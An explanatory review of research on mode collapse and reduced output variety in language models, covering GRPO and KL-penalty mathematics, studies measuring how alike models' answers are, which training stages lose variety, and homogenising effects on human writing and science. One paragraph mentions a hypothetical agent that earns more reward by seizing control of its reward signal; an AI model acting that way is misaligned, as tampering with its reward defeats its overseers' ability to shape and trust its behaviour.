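Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that always giving the same correct answer scores as well as spreading answers evenly over all the correct ones. They attribute the collapse in variety to sampling. GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of answers to each question, can reinforce only the answers that appear in the group. More common answers appear more often, so they get more reinforcement and become more common still. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16, and its probability falls the rest of the time. In a small simulation where the correct answers started out equally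 likely, training still settled on one of them at random.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself, and argue that collapse would occur even without sampling noise. Write p for an answer's current probability and a for its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. They show that under smooth training

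rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.5, and both correct answers have an advantage (reward minus average) of 0.5. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives 0.20 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so training favours the more common answer even though both earn the same reward.

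However, this equation only describes an optimiser that follows the gradient of a standard "softmax" policy. Another optimiser could double the weight on every correct answer at each step and then rescale. The two correct answers would keep their ratio of 4:1 and end at nearly 80% and 20%. Both optimisers push the same expected reward towards its maximum, but only the first raises the ratio between the two answers. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that collapse does not depend on the optimisation algorithm.

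Their own remedy illustrates this. It divides each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer, so common answers don't get extra reinforcement. The scaled reward doesn't favour variety by itself, because the probabilities cancel out when one averages it over the model's answers. Every policy that gives each answer some chance therefore has the same average. The remedy works because the algorithm treats the divisor as a fixed number when it calculates each update. In a simulated grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one, while the corrected version spread its visits over all four.

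d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, side with Lochab and colleagues on the cause. They built a benchmark of problems with several distinct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two linked points match, and a program that recognises which solution a model has found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three algorithms on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations its correct answers became less varied. They then stored one example of each solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally. This increased both accuracy and variety without changing the reward for solving a problem, although it did add a term to the training loss.

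So the optimiser produces collapse when correct answers tie, though the objective only allows it, whereas the objective favours collapse when one answer scores higher, and a weak KL penalty does little to stop it. Exact ties are normal when a program marks mathematics, but should be rare when a reward model scores poems to several decimal places. The argument that the objective causes collapse is therefore stronger for creative writing than for the mathematical problems most of these papers study.

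Even then, a learner may not fully adopt the behaviour its objective favours. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes an update rule that limits how much reinforcement each action gets. Under that rule, an agent that earns 10 for eating pizza and 100 for seizing control of its reward does not learn to choose only the second action, so it keeps some variety but gives up some reward.

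### Changing the penalty

The usual penalty, reverse KL, mainly discourages a model from giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, whereas forward KL mainly discourages it from dropping answers that the reference model gives. Switching to forward KL is a small change to the objective, and many researchers have expected it to preserve variety.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that their models produced a single style of solution when trained with a reverse KL penalty and several styles with a forward KL penalty. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Models trained with forward KL or a related penalty did better both on a single attempt and when allowed several. But the researchers also applied these penalties only to problems the model could already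 solve, so the type of penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

The mathematics gives a more qualified answer. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the best policy under forward KL is

π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Z − R(y)),

where Z is again chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers earn the same reward, they keep their starting ratio here too. The difference appears when the rewards differ. With β at 0.01, the two metaphors end up as follows.

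| | "River" | "Thief" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% |
| Equal rewards, either penalty | 80% | 20% |
| "Thief" earns 0.1 more, reverse KL | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| "Thief" earns 0.1 more, forward KL | 8% | 92% |

Forward KL therefore protects answers that score slightly worse, but doesn't help a good answer that was rare to begin with. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise warn that forward KL need not produce a varied model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful.

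### How alike models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how similar AI models' answers are in ordinary use. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had each model answer every request 50 times. To score the similarity of two answers, they used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The maximum score was 1. For 79% of the sets of 50 answers, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the researchers saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

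*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) showed that part of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request that express different ideas score about 0.7, because they share a topic, a style and a rough length. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

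Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis did not support the original description of two clusters. They had a language model read 2,150 of the original answers about time and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. The original description had understated how much one metaphor dominated, but time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a study without human answers can't show that the models' answers are less varied than people's.

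*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of scoring similarity by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers American students gave in an older study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, only 31% of the students named an oak.

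The comparison is imperfect, because the students listed as many examples as they could and most answered around 2004. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. So the comparison is fairly good evidence that models are more alike than people, at least when they name things.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models from different companies listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.5 to below 0.4 over that period. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The measure is also sensitive to style, so part of the trend may reflect similar formatting or phrasing. Parikh found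 no general trend after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had become more conventional, but some recent Claude models had become less so.

A model can also be extremely repetitive without resembling other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved one set of colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts that d'Aliberti and colleagues recorded, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Different models tended to produce different solutions, so two models together found more than either did alone. Perhaps the models differed because no colouring of a network has become the obvious answer through repetition in many texts, as the oak has.

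Users can reduce some of this repetition without changing the model. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about a third of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Models can also repeat the same few answers when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% "rambutan".

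### Where in training variety disappears

Companies usually train a chatbot in stages. A base model first learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. If reward were the main cause of reduced variety, most of the reduction should happen in the last stage.

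*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of outputs from Olmo 3, a family of open models, after each stage of post-training. The Think and Instruct versions go through the same three stages with different data. The RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

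| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before any reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the first drop to the data, since Think learned from the reasoning of only two other models while Instruct had more sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost much of its variety. Further training on the broader data restored about 40% of the loss in a typical task. Reinforcement learning could still reduce variety a lot where one method dominates. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

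Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because base models make many different mistakes that training removes. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The trade-off was clearest in story writing, where Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety, but a judging model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but the judge preferred its stories in only about half of comparisons.

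Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back further, to base models, which have not been trained as assistants. When asked to complete a sentence about time, these models produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added the words "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, Meta's Llama 3.1 base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%.

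Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama new metaphors during fine-tuning. One example comparing time to a river made that comparison much more common, but one example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences that a base model already has. It can also create new ones through repetition, since five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it.

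Parikh's results support the same conclusion. Given a short list of popular answers in each category, base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But the largest shift towards other models' answers came with fine-tuning. When asked for a word, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model never answered "serendipity". After fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time, and later training reduced this to 2%.

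A base model is trained to predict the next word, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 31% of people name an oak, a model that gives "oak" a probability of 31% has a lower loss than one that gives it 95%. This counts against the argument by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that the objective favours common continuations and smooths away unusual ones. Sameness in a base model is more likely to come from its training text, from imperfect learning or from the way people prompt it and sample its answers. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the training text, so they can't say which.

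### What people write with chatbots

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) tested how access to ideas from GPT-4 affects the stories people write. According to Patel and colleagues, readers judged the assisted stories more creative and better written, but these stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones were. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the ideas, even though this made the stories less varied overall.

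In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) separate the effect of using an assistant from the effect of how it was trained. They compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further using human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and less varied in words and content than essays written alone, while those written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of variety. The sameness came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone.

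This is good evidence that further training can make a writing assistant more homogenising, but it does not show that the reward was the cause. OpenAI had also fine-tuned InstructGPT on example answers, and the Olmo models lost most of their variety at that stage.

The pattern is stronger in text that a model writes alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, even when researchers changed the prompts and settings. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching materials from six models with materials written by people. About 96% of the models' mathematics problems asked students to calculate or construct something, and few asked them to analyse somebody else's reasoning. Commands made up 73% of the models' comments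 on essays, compared with 47% of human comments. If many teachers used such materials unchanged, their students would practise a narrower set of skills, but the study did not measure what teachers handed out.

Published writing hasn't always become less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied after language models arrived, by 18.9% on one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. This is probably because researchers adopt the tools unevenly and edit what the tools produce. Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that variation in style has fallen on Reddit and in scientific writing.

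A wide vocabulary can also hide a narrow range of ideas. During Olmo 3 Think's training, the score for variety of wording in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The conference papers could have changed in a similar way without the vocabulary measures detecting it.

### What scientists study and what people consume

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers to see whether the range of topics had narrowed. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. As with the stories, the tools seem to help individuals while reducing the variety of what they produce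 together.

The study did not randomly assign researchers to use AI, so other differences between those who used it and those who didn't may explain some of the reduction in variety. It also covers decades of machine learning, including many programs built for different objectives, so a shared objective is an unlikely cause. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects that others have already studied heavily, because it works best on questions with plenty of data.

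Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders that retrain on choices their own earlier recommendations had influenced. Users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and the users were no better off. This happened because the recommenders treated those choices as evidence of what people liked. It did not require an incentive to make people more predictable, such as the one that led the predictor to lower the variance of its target.

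The short-video platform's sleep campaign, which revealed an unnoticed demand for celebrity videos, provides some recent evidence from real users that a recommender can miss tastes it has not tested. It doesn't show that users as a group had become more alike, which would require comparing what different people watched.

### Shared models as an explanation

A chatbot that always compares time to a river can affect millions of essays, while a single writer with the same habit has little effect on literature. The chatbot's effect depends on how many people share the model and how varied its answers are. An invented example shows how these two factors combine, assuming that users are spread evenly over the available models and copy whatever metaphor they receive.

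| Models in use | Chance that two users get the same metaphor |
|---|---|
| One model that always says "river" | 100% |
| Ten models, each with its own single metaphor | 10% |
| Ten models that all say "river" 80% of the time | About 64% |
| One model that uses ten metaphors equally often | 10% |

Having ten companies instead of one may add very little variety if their models have similar tendencies, and a single model can produce as much variety as ten. Parikh's results resemble the third row more than the second, at least for one-word answers. If so, breaking up a dominant company would add little variety unless its successors trained their models differently.

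Padmakumar and He's experiment also suggests that sharing a model does not fully explain reduced variety. The essays of writers who all used GPT-3 did not become significantly more alike, but those of writers who shared a model with repetitive contributions did.

The amount that two systems have in common also does not predict how similar their decisions will be. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether systems built from a common model tend to fail the same people. On language tasks, the systems' decisions were most similar when developers left the common model unchanged and trained only a small addition. But decisions were about as similar among systems that shared 99.92% of the original model's parameters as among systems in which every parameter could change.

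Shared use explains a loss of variety that no single system's objective can. Doshi and Hauser's writers each produced a better story, so a score for the quality of individual stories would have recorded only an improvement. The loss appears when someone compares the stories with one another, which an objective that scores one answer at a time does not do. A company could add a comparison between answers, but even a model that never repeated itself to the same user might give every user the same ten ideas.

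Developers have considerable influence over how similar the answers are when many people use the same model. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and the later V3.2 descend from the same base model, but in Parikh's test V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. If everyone using V3-0324 had switched to V3.2, just as many people would have shared a model, but they would have received more varied answers.

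Essays written with AI may be similar because the writers share a model or because the model's output is repetitive. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some groups of writers the same model and others a mixture, using both repetitive and varied versions of each model. If sharing a model matters mainly because models are repetitive, essays written with a varied model should differ nearly as much as those of people writing alone, even when everyone uses that model.
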